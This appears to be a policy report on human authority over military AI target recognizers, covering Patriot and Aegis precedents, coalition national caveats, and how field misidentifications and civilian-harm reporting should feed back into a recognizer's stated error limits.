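A weapon control status sets what units may fire at, regardless of the weapon's mode. The area air defense commander, usually the senior air commander in a theater, declares it for a particular area and time, or delegates that power to a subordinate.

| Status | What units may fire at | If software labels a friendly aircraft as a missile |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | Targets they must engage in self-defense or on orders | A crew that seems to be under attack may still fire |
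| Tight (the normal status) | Targets identified as hostile | The crew may fire if the label makes the aircraft count as hostile |
| Free | Anything not positively identified as friendly | The crew may fire unless something else identifies the aircraft as friendly |

The same commanders may set all three. The U.S. Air Force's advisory paper *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025) adds that they may delegate this power down to the tactical level.

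None of the three settings checks whether a label is right. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado fired in self-defense, which even "hold" permits. An order called "engage hold" stops Patriot from firing automatically at one object while the automatic mode stays on for the rest. Its main purpose is to avoid firing twice at the same target. A crew could also use it on an object whose label they doubted, but only if they doubted it in time.

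### Aegis doctrine statements

The crew of an Aegis ship can write rules, called doctrine statements, that tell the combat system how to react to certain objects. An invented one might read:

> If an object is within 20 miles, below 1,000 feet, closing at more than 600 knots and not answering IFF, engage it automatically.

The crew writes a statement of the criteria in advance, a commander approves it, and somebody activates it when the ship needs it. The software then compares every object it tracks with the criteria until somebody deactivates the statement.

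Public documents contain little about who approves and activates these statements. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a Navy specification for combat system manuals, refers to crews inserting doctrine that adjusts and selects the system's automated reactions. *Battle Orders*, an undated training note for Navy officers, says a ship's captain should set equipment modes and decide how much weapons-release authority to give the tactical action officer, who directs the ship's weapons on the captain's behalf. The captain therefore probably approves the statements, and the tactical action officer may activate them within the captain's instructions.

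Preset criteria for automatic engagement are the closest existing thing to a conditional permission. People choose them when they have time to think, and an investigator can read them afterward. But typical criteria, such as speed and height, describe the target and don't establish whether the software is working in conditions that testers have covered.

A captain could add that information. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)* requires manuals to give crews material for writing their ship's doctrine, including what the system can and can't do in each mode, in both clear and cluttered environments. A captain could therefore restrict a statement to clear conditions, or to times when the ship's IFF is working. Writing such restrictions takes technical knowledge, and Filipoff warns in *How the Fleet Forgot to Fight, Pt. 4* that scripted training can hide a decline in that knowledge.

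### What authority levels depend on

The U.S. Army lists four things that determine how tightly to control air defense fire: how many units a commander has to control, how crowded the airspace is, the phase of the operation and political sensitivities. Commanders also consider their trust in subordinates and standard planning factors, such as weather and terrain, when deciding how much authority to delegate. The U.S. Air Force expects the area air defense commander to limit delegated authority according to the threat level and the complexity of engagements.

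Operating conditions therefore affect authority. Crowded airspace matters especially because a false label is more likely where there are thousands of friendly flights for each missile. But neither list includes the conditions in which the software was validated. A commander who considers the weather will probably think about visibility and roads, and may give a trusted crew full authority in snow without knowing that the crew's recognizer hasn't been tested in snow.

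### Patriot's authority after 2003

Commanders changed Patriot's arrangements twice during the 2003 war. After the Tornado's loss, they wanted another check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so no launcher could fire until it was returned to ready.

On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile, and the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired and destroyed the F/A-18. According to Hawley, there was no missile. Radar interference had created a false track, and the interceptor's own seeker then found the aircraft. (Hawley's 2007 report had described the F/A-18 itself as misclassified.)

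The director had in effect authorized an attack without realizing it. An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to stop the missile in flight, but Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted. Directive 3000.09, in the edition annotated by CNAS, now requires displays that make clear which actions the operator must perform and which the system will. A label reading "ready: will fire automatically" would have met that requirement.

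The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's fire, then prohibited any engagement that its controllers had not specifically authorized, even in self-defense. Waiting for authorization was often too slow for ballistic missiles. Hawley thinks the rule effectively ended Patriot's role in the fighting, though no more missiles came. Similar restrictions still applied in 2017. The Army's 2020 manual recognizes a right of self-defense in all its air defense rules, but Patriot crews typically receive orders from a higher authority before they engage aircraft.

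Around 2006 the Army also tested a new center at battalion headquarters, modeled on the combat information center of an Aegis cruiser. The new center would have taken over firing decisions from two people in a van. As Hawley noted, the Army first had to show that the center gave a better picture of the airspace and that its staff could still decide in time.

These changes gave the decision to someone else or added a step before it. Public accounts do not mention a rule that made automatic mode depend on operating conditions, such as working IFF or airspace clear of friendly aircraft. Such a rule might have had few drawbacks in 2003, since the Defense Science Board noted that Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in that war.

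### An authority table for the invented recognizer

Suppose the drone's maker adds an automatic engagement mode without changing version 2.1 of the recognizer. The draft legal condition requires an operator to check every image, so the lawyers would have to reopen their review. Senior officials would also have to approve the weapon under Directive 3000.09, because the exemption for defensive systems does not cover a drone that searches for tanks. They could approve it, because US policy does not require a human in the loop (Horowitz, 2025, *Autonomous Weapon Systems*).

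Automatic mode would often be a bad idea even inside the validity limit. By day, with 20 trucks for every armored vehicle, about 30% of declarations are wrong, and an operator would have to notice each mistake in time to stop the attack. With one truck per armored vehicle, about 2% are wrong. The table therefore applies only to areas where intelligence staff expect no more than one truck per armored vehicle and no buses or other untested vehicles. The ranks and times in the table are proposals.

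| Situation | Who may activate automatic mode | On what information | Time to decide | What operators do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Inside:** day, no snow, tested range | Brigade watch officer, for one hour | A snow report less than 30 minutes old and the estimate of vehicles | 5 minutes | Approve each attack after checking the image |
| **At the edge:** night, or snow or low sun expected within the hour | Brigade commander, for 30 minutes | The same, plus the night error rates and the forecast | 15 minutes | The same, with a second sensor at night |
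| **Outside:** snow, or sun within 5° of the horizon | Brigade commander, but only after the division commander accepts the risk in writing | The gap in the tests, the vehicles expected and the other weapons available | Hours, so staff must ask in advance | Identify targets by other means |
| **Unknown:** the snow report is too old | Nobody | A new report | 10 minutes to get one | Identify targets by other means |

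Night is at the edge because the night trials included few trucks. As in the order for Area GRANITE, anyone who sees snow may stop the attacks, here by switching off the automatic mode. Software could enforce part of the table. IEEE Systems, Man and Cybernetics Magazine (2022) describes a decision aid, demonstrated in an international exercise, that prevents weapon release until it completes every step, including positive identification. A similar program could keep the automatic mode locked until the watch officer enters a recent snow report.

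### Accepting the risk of untested use

The "outside" row requires the brigade commander to decide whether the unit needs the automatic mode at that moment, and the division commander to decide whether that need justifies a risk nobody has measured, including the risk to civilians. If one officer can make both decisions with a single switch, the officer may accept that risk without noticing it, much as the Patriot director authorized an attack without meaning to.

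Under the Army's manual, commanders, including the division commander, may delegate authority but remain responsible for what their subordinates do with it. The Institute for Defense Analyses describes the use of autonomous systems as a delegation of decision rights with poorly understood effects, which is another reason to have a named person sign the authorization.

No amount of seniority reveals an error rate that testers haven't measured, but a commander can limit the harm by limiting the number of attacks. If only two drones may fly and each carries one warhead, they can attack at most two wrong vehicles, even if the recognizer mistakes every truck in snow for a tank. An acceptance could read:

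> **Area GRANITE, 23 December, 0900 to 1000 local time.** Nobody has measured how often version 2.1 mistakes other vehicles for armored ones in snow. The division commander accepts this risk because enemy armor is approaching the bridge and no other weapon is in range. Military police closed the road to civilians at 0700, and the reconnaissance platoon is watching it. No more than two drones may attack. Accepting the risk does not activate automatic mode. The brigade commander must activate it separately and must cancel it if civilian vehicles appear.

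The colonel's waiver in the draft manual would not be enough for automatic engagement, because it is meant for cases where an operator still decides on each attack. In automatic mode nobody makes that decision, which is a reason to require a signature from someone more senior.

### When a raid leaves seconds

Suppose enemy tanks leave a wood 500 meters from a brigade outpost and drive toward it at 40 kilometers per hour. They will reach it in 45 seconds, so all the times in the table are too long. If an operator needs ten seconds to approve each attack, the drones can attack four tanks before the rest arrive. Automatic mode would help against ten tanks, but only if somebody had already activated it.

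Missiles can leave even less time. Montgomery (2019), in *Trust in the Machine*, imagines a US destroyer near a Chinese-held reef whose captain has set Aegis to require an operator's permission, a normal peacetime precaution. The crew has less than five seconds between the alarm and the impact of several supersonic missiles, and the interceptors launch too late. In practice, the captain had made the engagement decision long before, when choosing the mode.

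The brigade can write the permission in advance, as an Aegis crew does. For example, the brigade commander could let the outpost's leader activate automatic mode for ten minutes if tanks leave the wood by day and there is no snow. In snow, the outpost would need the division commander's acceptance beforehand. Without that acceptance, soldiers who can see the tanks may still fire at them with other weapons.

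### When communications fail

Under a current Army rule, the commander of a unit that loses all contact with higher headquarters takes full responsibility for firing decisions and continues under the existing rules of engagement, the last weapon control status and earlier directives. The unit therefore has more authority to fire when it has less information about friendly aircraft. If the last status was "free", it stays in force until the declared period ends, even if the situation has changed.

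An automatic permission for the recognizer should expire. An operator who loses contact with the brigade could keep using it until the end of the current hour if there was no snow, and then go back to approving each attack, because the operator can see snow but can't tell whether a convoy of buses is coming. If the drone loses its link to the operator, automatic attacks should stop at once, as in the order for Area GRANITE.

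The brigade could accept the resulting risk of jamming for a drone searching a road, where a missed tank can be found again later. The risk would be harder to accept for a gun defending a base against rockets, so a commander might reasonably leave its automatic mode on.

### Pushing authority down or holding it up

The best argument for letting lower-level commanders authorize automatic engagement is speed. Hawley criticizes the Army's use of Patriot, but he thinks a highly automated mode is necessary against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, because people who have to approve every shot could be overwhelmed. The Heritage Foundation's *Improving Aegis Ballistic Missile Defense Command and Control* describes a similar Navy principle, in which planning is central but individual commanders carry out the plan when time is extremely short. *Fighting Doctrine (Notebook)*, a Navy training note,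 says ships should take the initiative and inform superiors of the results.

Senior approval may not improve an identification either. In a scenario from The Cove, an Australian Army forum, an officer has 90 seconds to authorize a strike that a model recommends with a confidence of 0.94, and the legal adviser has 30 seconds. A general with the same score and time would know no more about the target. People also misidentify targets without a model. CNA (2018), a research organization, found that misidentification accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan.

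*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that autonomy is most useful in the conditions where it is also most dangerous, including lost communications, because models are fragile there and operators trust them too readily. It calls for Congress to set a minimum level of human involvement in decisions to use lethal force. Higher headquarters may also know about friendly flights or diplomatic risks that a crew can't see. Even Montgomery, who wants forces to trust machines more, warns that an accidental shot near China could escalate into a wider conflict. Hawley adds that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, so delegating authority to that crew amounts to delegating it to the software.

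The best way to divide authority over a recognizer's automatic mode depends on who has the relevant information. The operator and the watch officer are the first to see snow, so both should be able to switch the mode off, and the watch officer should be able to switch it on within its validated limits. They have no special knowledge of what happens outside those limits, and the decision to use the mode there is mainly about how much unmeasured risk to impose on other people. A senior commander should make that decision in advance. A brigade that forgets to request this authorization before the first snowfall will have to fight without the automatic mode.

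## Reconciling limits among coalition partners

In a coalition, a commander may direct another country's drones but cannot lift that country's limits on their use. Two governments can also set different limits for the same recognizer. Coalitions have decades of experience with restrictions on where troops may go and which missions they may carry out. No public example concerns a recognizer's error rates, so applying this experience to recognizers is an inference.

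### How countries declare caveats and refuse targets

A national caveat is a restriction that a state places on what its forces may do within a coalition. Sõnaveeb, an Estonian dictionary portal, defines a caveat in NATO operations as a restriction that keeps commanders from using a country's forces fully in line with the approved plan. A limit that the plan already sets for everyone, such as a ban on relying on the recognizer in snow, is therefore not a caveat, and no country has to declare it as one.

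Under NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021), the procedure runs roughly like this:

1. Each country declares its caveats as early as possible in planning, to NATO's political council, its military headquarters and the task force.
2. The military headquarters sends the task force the caveats that affect targeting.
3. The task force commander takes them into account when choosing targets and assigning them.
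4. A national representative checks the targets assigned to that country's forces. The representative can approve a target within limits set by the government at home, refer it to that government, or veto the country's participation.

Officers call this representative the "red card holder", although the 2021 doctrine dropped the term while keeping the veto. The veto covers only the representative's own country, so partner B can keep its aircraft out of an attack but can't stop partner A from carrying it out. A host nation has more influence, because NATO needs the host's consent for targeting on its territory.

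Red card holders work with lawyers and intelligence experts. *Optimizing Coalition Air Warfare* (Jacobsen and Saugmann, 2019) describes how the team asks whether it may strike a target, whether it wants to, and whether it can with the weapons available. To answer these questions for a drone with the invented recognizer, the team would need the recognizer's card as well as the target folder.

NATO commanders have kept spreadsheets of each contingent's caveats since at least the Bosnian operations of the 1990s, according to Auerswald and Saideman, in *NATO at War* (2009). Entries for the recognizer might look like this:

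| | Partner A | Partner B |
|---|---|---|
| Software version | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Use at night | Permitted with an image check and a second sensor | Prohibited |
| Whom the rule covers | A's drone operators | B's drone operators and any B officer who approves an attack |
| Reason | Test results meet A's standard | Test results do not meet B's standard |
| Who can change it | A's operations headquarters, in a day | B's defense ministry, in weeks |

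The reason for B's caveat matters because a new test might remove a caveat based on thin evidence but not one based on a political agreement. Under NATO doctrine, the targeting annex to an operation plan must already list the criteria for positive identification, and the details for casualty estimates must include software versions. Adding the recognizer's version would be a small change.

### What caveats did in Afghanistan and Libya

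NATO commanders in Afghanistan worked with 50 to 80 known restrictions, plus an unknown number of informal ones. Some contingents could not operate in the more dangerous south, and at least one could not deploy its troops at night. A Canadian member of parliament who had stayed at a German base said this was the German contingent, but German politicians and officers denied it.

Drawing on about 85 interviews with officials and officers, Saideman and Auerswald concluded in *Comparing Caveats* (2012) that caveats and a shortage of troops eased the pressure on insurgents and forced the United States to nearly double its force in 2009. They don't separate the effect of the caveats from that of the shortage, so it is unclear how much the caveats contributed. The practical difficulties are better documented. Red card holders often had to call home for permission, which took time, and commanders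 sometimes discovered an unwritten caveat only when they needed the troops. Some units also avoided certain operations because they feared a political reaction at home.

Saideman and Auerswald found that coalition governments were especially likely to impose caveats, because each party could demand conditions for its consent. If B's night rule came from such a bargain, a good test result might not change it, because the parties would have to negotiate again.

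The same scholars' book, *NATO in Afghanistan*, extends the argument to the 2011 air campaign in Libya. The Netherlands sent F-16s to help enforce a no-fly zone but did not let them attack ground targets, so planners had to assign those attacks to other countries' aircraft. It is harder to establish how much this hindered the campaign.

### Why the same recognizer can have different limits

Two countries can apply the same standard and still reach different limits because they ran different tests. Suppose both permit night use, with a second sensor, only if the upper end of the 95% interval for the false declaration rate is below 20%. Country A found 9 false declarations in tests on 100 trucks, and Country B found 9 in tests on 50, so only Country A can permit night use under the standard.

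| Night trials | Trucks wrongly declared | Rate (95% interval) | Meets the standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner A | 9 of 100 | 9% (4 to 16%) | Yes |
| Partner B | 9 of 50 | 18% (9 to 31%) | No |
| Both together | 18 of 150 | 12% (7 to 18%) | Yes |

If the true rates were equal, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in nine. Combining the results would let B permit night use and would raise A's estimate from 9 to 12%, so A would have to correct its card. But the countries should combine results only if they tested the same software at similar ranges on similar trucks. If B's trucks had been driving for hours and A's had been parked, B may have found a condition that A's testers missed. In that case, A should tighten its own limit.

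The countries may also have different legal duties. Many allies are parties to Additional Protocol I, which requires them, when in doubt, to presume that a normally civilian object, such as a house or school, is not in military use. The United States recorded a reservation to the 2021 NATO doctrine because it did not accept a legal presumption of civilian status. The Pentagon added a similar presumption to its law of war manual in 2023, so the gap may have narrowed, but two countries' lawyers could still disagree about how much doubt a declaration may leave.

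A and B may have different software versions because B bought an export version or A installed version 2.2 a month before B did. The two recognizers may have the same name and display, but the error rates of A's recognizer do not apply to B's.

Secrecy can keep the countries from discovering any of this. An ally may receive a card that permits night use without receiving the results of the trials behind it. The war in Afghanistan is a partial precedent. Germany's mandate excluded the separate US-led counterterrorism operation, so Germany could not distribute its reconnaissance pictures if that operation might use them. Some allies in the NATO mission took part in both operations, so they might not receive the pictures, as Auerswald and Saideman explain.

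### A night strike in support of another country's troops

Suppose B's infantry hold a village on a clear night. A's drone classifies a vehicle on the approach road as armored, the operator checks the image, and a second sensor confirms the target. A's rules now permit the attack. A asks for approval from B's controller, a soldier who directs air attacks near B's troops.

When partner A operates a sensor in support of partner B, A's limits govern the sensor and its recognizer. If B has a caveat against using the recognizer after dark, it restricts only B's forces, so A's operator may keep using it then. If A's limits rule out using the recognizer in snow, B can't relax them, even when its forces badly need the support.

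A's limits also govern the weapon, which A's lawyers reviewed. A's operator or red card holder can refuse the attack even if B's controller wants it.

B's limits govern the approval. Under NATO doctrine, authority and responsibility for any weapon used in close air support rest with the supported commander, who in this case is B's. That commander may let the controller approve particular attacks. The wording of B's caveat determines whether the controller may approve this one. A caveat that read "B's forces shall not operate the recognizer at night" would allow the approval, because A is operating the recognizer. B's actual caveat also covers officers who approve attacks, so the controller can't rely on the declaration.

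The controller can still approve the attack if B's soldiers identify the vehicle themselves, for example through a thermal sight. The declaration then only tells them where to look, and their identification must be good enough without it. Suppose soldiers using the sight correctly confirm 90% of armored vehicles but also wrongly confirm 5% of trucks, and there are 20 trucks per armored vehicle. If they checked every vehicle on the road, only 47% of their confirmations would be right. If they check only vehicles that the recognizer has declared, the share rises to 82%, assuming B's false declaration rate of 18%, a detection rate of 90%, and that the recognizer and the soldiers make mistakes independently. Under B's caveat, the controller can't count that improvement, so the soldiers should wait until they see something more specific, such as a turret and gun.

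The task force commander could satisfy the wording of B's caveat by moving the approval to one of A's officers. That officer would know less than B about where B's vehicles are, however, and the recognizer does not distinguish friendly from enemy armor.

On 2 March 2026, Kuwaiti forces shot down three US F-15E fighters over Kuwait during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members survived, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that a single Kuwaiti fighter had fired three missiles. The October update of the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) still gave no cause. No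 public finding links the losses to a recognizer or a caveat, so they are evidence only that allies can have trouble identifying each other's aircraft. Forces can also misidentify their own aircraft. Slayton's *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (2026) reported that an American F-16 was lost on 4 December after what the US military called "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft.

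The common order should therefore keep B's approval and specify what it may rest on:

> **Support to B's troops in the village, 22 December, 1700 to 2300 local time.**  
> **Recognizer.** Only A's operators may use version 2.1. They must check the image and confirm each declaration with a second sensor. If they see snow, they must stop relying on declarations.  
> **Reports.** When A's operators report a vehicle to B, they must state whether the recognizer, another sensor or a person identified it.  
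> **Identification.** B's troops must identify the target without the recognizer. B's controller must check that the target is not a friendly vehicle.  
> **Approval.** B's controller approves each attack. A's operator may still refuse.  
> **No identification.** If B's troops cannot identify the vehicle, the drone must keep watching and must not attack. The controller may request flares over the road.

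The order also needs a rule for emergencies. In 2006, countries with caveats agreed that commanders could use their forces anywhere in Afghanistan "in extremis". Nobody knew exactly what that meant, so commanders could not plan on it. Here B could state in advance whether its controller may accept A's identification once enemy vehicles have fired on the village. If B refuses, the troops in the village should know before dark that they may need another weapon.

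### One limit for all, or different tasks

The simplest solution is to apply the strictest limit to everyone. Staff then have one rule to remember, and it doesn't matter whose drone supports whose troops. But in late December at 48 degrees north, B's night rule would deprive the whole coalition of the recognizer for nearly 15 hours a day. The restrictions also grow with the number of partners. If ten countries each prohibited a random 10% of the 96 combinations of light, weather, terrain and range, only about a third (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%) would remain open to all of them.

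A coalition can instead assign tasks by nationality, as NATO did in Libya. A's drones would search at night and B's by day. Each force then works within its own limits, and the partners don't have to agree on error rates. But A does all the night work, and unequal burdens caused much resentment in Afghanistan. The division also fails when A supports B's troops, or when A's declaration appears on B's screen as a tank symbol with no indication of its source.

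That second problem may become more common as allies share more software. NATO (2026) announced that its version of the Maven Smart System had reached full technical operational capability on 22 June. A NATO official praised the ability to share data under common standards while respecting national sovereignty. B could apply its own night rule to shared declarations if each symbol included its source as well as the conditions and software version. If the source is missing, only the strictest limit is safe to apply.

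Sharing test evidence addresses the cause of some disagreements. In the invented case, it could remove B's caveat without anyone lowering a standard. But it takes longer and can't settle a legal or political disagreement. A coalition that is already fighting will usually have to divide tasks by nationality while it works on the evidence.

A can share evidence without disclosing every figure. It could confirm that the upper end of its interval is below B's 20% maximum, or invite B's testers to bring their own trucks to the next trial. B would learn more from the trial, because it could see which vehicles and conditions the trial included. European military airworthiness authorities already have a process for recognizing one another's approvals, which coalition partners could adapt for recognizers.

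### NATO's work on common testing

NATO has common principles for AI but no published standard for testing a recognizer. It set up its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board in 2022 to help allies apply its six principles, which include reliability. The board began work on a certification standard in February 2023 and hoped to finish it that year, but there is no public sign that it did. NATO's revised AI strategy of July 2024 called for an alliance-wide network to test and evaluate AI, using national and NATO test centers.

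More recent work covers parts of the problem. NATO (2025) published a framework for data quality, partly to improve the data that allies use to train AI tools. Better data could make recognizers more accurate, but B would still not know how many trucks A tested at night. Countries also write their own guidance. The US Department of Defense's guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems, *T&E of AIES Guidebook* (2025), discusses how to generalize from particular tests, which is what B has to do with A's results.

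A full certification standard might take years, because allies would have to agree on acceptable error rates. They could agree sooner on a form for reporting test results. The form would list the software version, the test conditions, the number and type of vehicles, and the mistakes made in each condition. Each country could still set its own limit, and all of them could see when a model had not been tested in a condition such as snow.

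## Feeding misidentifications back into the stated limits

A form for test results lets allies compare what their testers measured before the fighting began. Once units use a recognizer in the field, they will see mistakes that no tester saw, such as a bus identified as a tank. These mistakes are good evidence that a limit needs to change, but the drone operators who see them don't change the limit; a program office does.

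### From a mistaken bus to a new card

Suppose that in January an operator rejects a declaration by the invented recognizer because the "armored vehicle" in the image is plainly a bus. Its tests included no buses. Seven things must happen before other crews can benefit:

1. The operator detects the error. If the operator had accepted the declaration, somebody would have to examine the wreck.
2. The drone saves the image, the score, the threshold, the software version, the time, the range and the camera angle. A drone that carries its own warhead must transmit all this before impact, and jamming may prevent it.
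3. The unit reports the mistake to the program office as well as to its own headquarters.
4. Engineers establish the cause by running the image through version 2.1 again and trying other buses. They also find out which other units operate near buses.
5. The program office changes the limit or the model. It can add a line to the card in hours, but retraining and retesting could take weeks.
6. The office notifies every user, including allies and units about to deploy.
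7. Each user confirms receipt. If 60 units each miss one message in 20, the chance that all of them get a particular message is under 5% (0.95⁶⁰).

### The recorders that US commanders declined

In 1991 the Patriot project office learned about the drift in the range gate from Israeli recordings. Patriot had no internal data recorder. Portable ones were available, but according to GAO, US commanders believed that a recorder could shut the system down unexpectedly. That fear was reasonable with Scuds on the way, but the Army could have tried a recorder on a battery away from the fighting. One might have been enough, because the clock error grew the same way in every battery running that software. A learned recognizer needs recorders in many places, since its mistakes depend on the local vehicles, terrain and weather.

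The corrected software took ten days to reach Dhahran because the Army had to arrange air and ground transport in wartime. Installing a new version also meant shutting a battery down for at least an hour or two. An order to restart every eight hours would have needed no transport, so the Army could have sent it while the engineers were still working.

Officials had found the cause but not which other batteries were at risk. They only needed to ask each battery how long it had been running. After the war, officials told GAO about an endurance test to check that long running times caused no other problems. The failure in the field had therefore added a condition to the tests, but too late to protect the soldiers at Dhahran.

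### Repairs after Gettysburg

Information about the failures on USS Gettysburg stopped at the reporting step. Key systems had been failing for weeks before the ship shot down a Navy jet, and the strike group had left the IFF failures essentially unaddressed, according to Air Force Times. The Navy later found the IFF problem across the fleet. A senior officer told reporters in December 2025 that the Navy had invested over $55 million since the shootdown in correcting Aegis deficiencies, The War Zone reported. That sum covers Aegis generally, so the cost of the IFF repairs alone is unknown. Another officer said the software work was still under way and mentioned 15 training initiatives.

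Those repairs followed the loss of a jet, but near misses can provide the same evidence with less harm. Task & Purpose reported that Central Command's first statement mentioned only the jet the ship shot down. The investigation also covered a jet that the second missile narrowly missed and a third friendly aircraft that the crew tracked but did not fire at. Engineers and trainers need all three cases, because whatever made the crew hold fire on the third aircraft might help other crews.

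### Existing channels

Armed forces already have several ways to report what went wrong, but they designed these for other purposes. The table describes common practice, and the last column applies that practice to the invented recognizer.

| Channel | What prompts a report | What staff try to find out | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment failure reports | Equipment stops working properly | What failed and how to repair it | A recognizer that confidently labels a bus as a tank seems to be working |
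| Battle damage assessment | An attack | How badly the target is damaged and whether to attack again | Whether the target was really a tank |
| Civilian harm assessment | A sign or claim that an attack hurt civilians | Whether it did, and why | Attacks on empty trucks or friendly vehicles |
| Lessons-learned centers | A unit's report or a study of an operation | What other units should do differently | Mistakes by a version that entered service last week |

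When an operator rejects a false declaration, the rejection may not prompt a report in any of these channels. Yet if operators catch 80% of the trucks wrongly declared by day, as in the earlier example, their rejections contain four-fifths of the evidence of those errors, and nobody has been hurt in those cases. The drone's software should log rejections automatically, and somebody has to read the logs as part of the post-mission analysis that CSIS recommends.

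### US civilian harm offices in 2025 and 2026

Staff who assess civilian harm try to establish who was in a struck vehicle, so they could be among the best sources on a recognizer's worst mistakes. The Pentagon adopted a plan for assessing and reducing civilian harm in 2022, with 133 actions due by the end of September 2025. The DoD Inspector General (2026) found that the department had not fully met any of the plan's 11 objectives by then. The Army was building a database to store incident reports in a standard form. It was on track for first use on 1 October 2025, but the Army stopped funding it. The committee in charge of the plan last met in December 2024.

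The number of people doing this work fell from a little under 200 to about two dozen by the time the United States attacked Iran in 2026, according to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). Central Command, which oversees operations in the Middle East, had asked to keep all 16 of its civilian-protection staff and said it needed at least nine, but it was left with one. Its leaders had warned that cuts would bring "an increased risk of target misidentification".

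The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which federal law requires, shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025. Turse (2026) reported in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the center was developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments, and that officials said its staff could not investigate major incidents. The assistant might help nine people review more reports, but it can't give them access to the worst cases.

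One of those cases was an American airstrike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 100 children. Early reports on the investigation attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, a kind of error that a recognizer's card would not cover. Senators asked whether the staff cuts had contributed, but the available evidence is not enough to tell.

The department's leaders have defended the smaller program. The Army's acting secretary called it redundant in February 2025. The under secretary for policy told the inspector general that the center still complied with the law because it had full-time staff. The inspector general replied that the law also requires the center to perform specific tasks. Madison Hunke of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, an advocacy group, told The Intercept (2026) that the department was breaking both the law and its own policies.

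In April 2026 the under secretary proposed restoring 70 full-time posts, and in August Defense One still said only that this could happen soon. *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026) reported that no American delegation would attend a September meeting at NATO headquarters, although the United States had co-founded the effort. Allies therefore had one less chance to compare mistakes with the Americans.

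Even a fully staffed office might be too slow to keep up with changes to a recognizer. The inspector general wanted the Joint Staff to send commands sample materials faster, including a policy on positive identification. The Joint Staff answered that it could not speed up its five-phase process for lessons learned without risking the quality of the lessons. That is a fair point about doctrine, but crews may be using version 2.9 by the time a careful lesson about version 2.1 arrives, so interim restrictions need a faster route.

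### Whether anyone must report an AI incident

US law requires the Pentagon to have a policy for recording civilian harm and identifying its causes, whether or not software contributed. An assessor could therefore list a recognizer's mistake as a cause, but only if the record shows that a recognizer identified the target.

Duties specific to military AI are less clear. NSPM-11, the White House memorandum of June 2026, defines "AI incident response" as preparing for, detecting, analyzing and recovering from degraded performance or lost data. None of its published orders uses the term, though its classified annex may. The memorandum also called for a policy on AI in national security systems, including "reporting requirements", by 3 September. That phrase could mean reports of mistaken attacks or only a yearly list of AI projects.

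The definition might not cover the bus, because a recognizer that has always mistaken buses for tanks has not degraded, and crews already expect some errors from the 2% false declaration rate on its card. A useful duty would instead cover every attack on the wrong object and any kind of mistake not listed on the card.

Congress may also require incident reports. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) covered a Senate committee's approval of new rules. According to NOTUS, the incident reports in the Senate's defense bill would go to Congress. That requirement might not cover the hypothetical recognizer, because a weapon whose operator approves every attack is semi-autonomous. The program office would need its own reports either way.

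### Why two mistakes in 40 can mislead

Suppose a brigade assesses 40 daytime encounters with trucks and finds that the recognizer wrongly declared two of them armored vehicles. That is 5%, more than twice the card's daytime rate of 2%. But the 95% interval runs from about 0.6% to 17%, which includes both that rate and the night rate of 9%. Exactly two mistakes in 40 would occur about 14% of the time if the true rate were 2%, and about 18% of the time if it were 9%. The sample therefore does little to show whether the recognizer is performing as it did in the daytime tests.

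A larger sample would help. Four mistakes in 200 trucks would give an interval of 0.5 to 5.0%, and 18 in 200 would give 5.4 to 13.9%. But these intervals are reliable only if the assessed trucks are representative of all the trucks that came into view, and in field records they rarely are.

Suppose 1,000 trucks come into view by day. The recognizer wrongly declares 20 of them as armor, operators reject 16 of those declarations, and the drones attack the other four trucks. If staff examine only the attacks on trucks, they will calculate an error rate of 100%. If they work from damage reports that list all four wrecks as destroyed armor, they will calculate a rate of 0%. The true rate is 2%, but staff can calculate it only if they know about the 980 trucks that the recognizer correctly ignored.

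Official casualty counts are even less suited to this purpose, because a count of deaths doesn't show how many targets staff identified correctly. The counts can also be incomplete. The Pentagon acknowledged that its operations killed 153 civilians in 2025, but that figure left out deaths from airstrikes on boats, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). In 2021 the inspector general found that incomplete casualty records kept Central Command from developing proper lessons.

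The remedy is to save a random sample of everything the camera sees, including vehicles the recognizer did not declare, and have people label the images. This would also reveal tanks the recognizer missed, which otherwise go unrecorded. Labeling takes time, and some vehicles will be too blurred to identify. Staff should count those separately, because leaving them out would probably overstate the recognizer's accuracy.

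Fear of blame also distorts the data. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the Patriot director involved in the 2003 F/A-18 loss, and investigators held Gettysburg's captain responsible for the 2024 shootdown. The Navy said it had taken action against those involved but withheld their names and any punishments. An operator who has just approved an attack on a bus could reasonably worry about reporting it. Automatic logs reduce the need for operators to report their own mistakes. Armed forces can also keep safety reports separate from disciplinary investigations, as the US Air Force does after serious aircraft accidents. Confidentiality should not, however, protect someone who deliberately broke a limit.

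### When to restrict use at once

The brigade shouldn't wait for 200 trucks if the first few mistakes are serious. These criteria are proposals, and any one of them would justify an immediate interim restriction:

- The recognizer declares an untested kind of object to be a target, and somebody attacks it or would have attacked it without the image check.
- Two units report the same new kind of mistake within a week.
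- A random sample contains more mistakes than the tested rate would produce 95% of the time. By day, that means at least three in 40 trucks.
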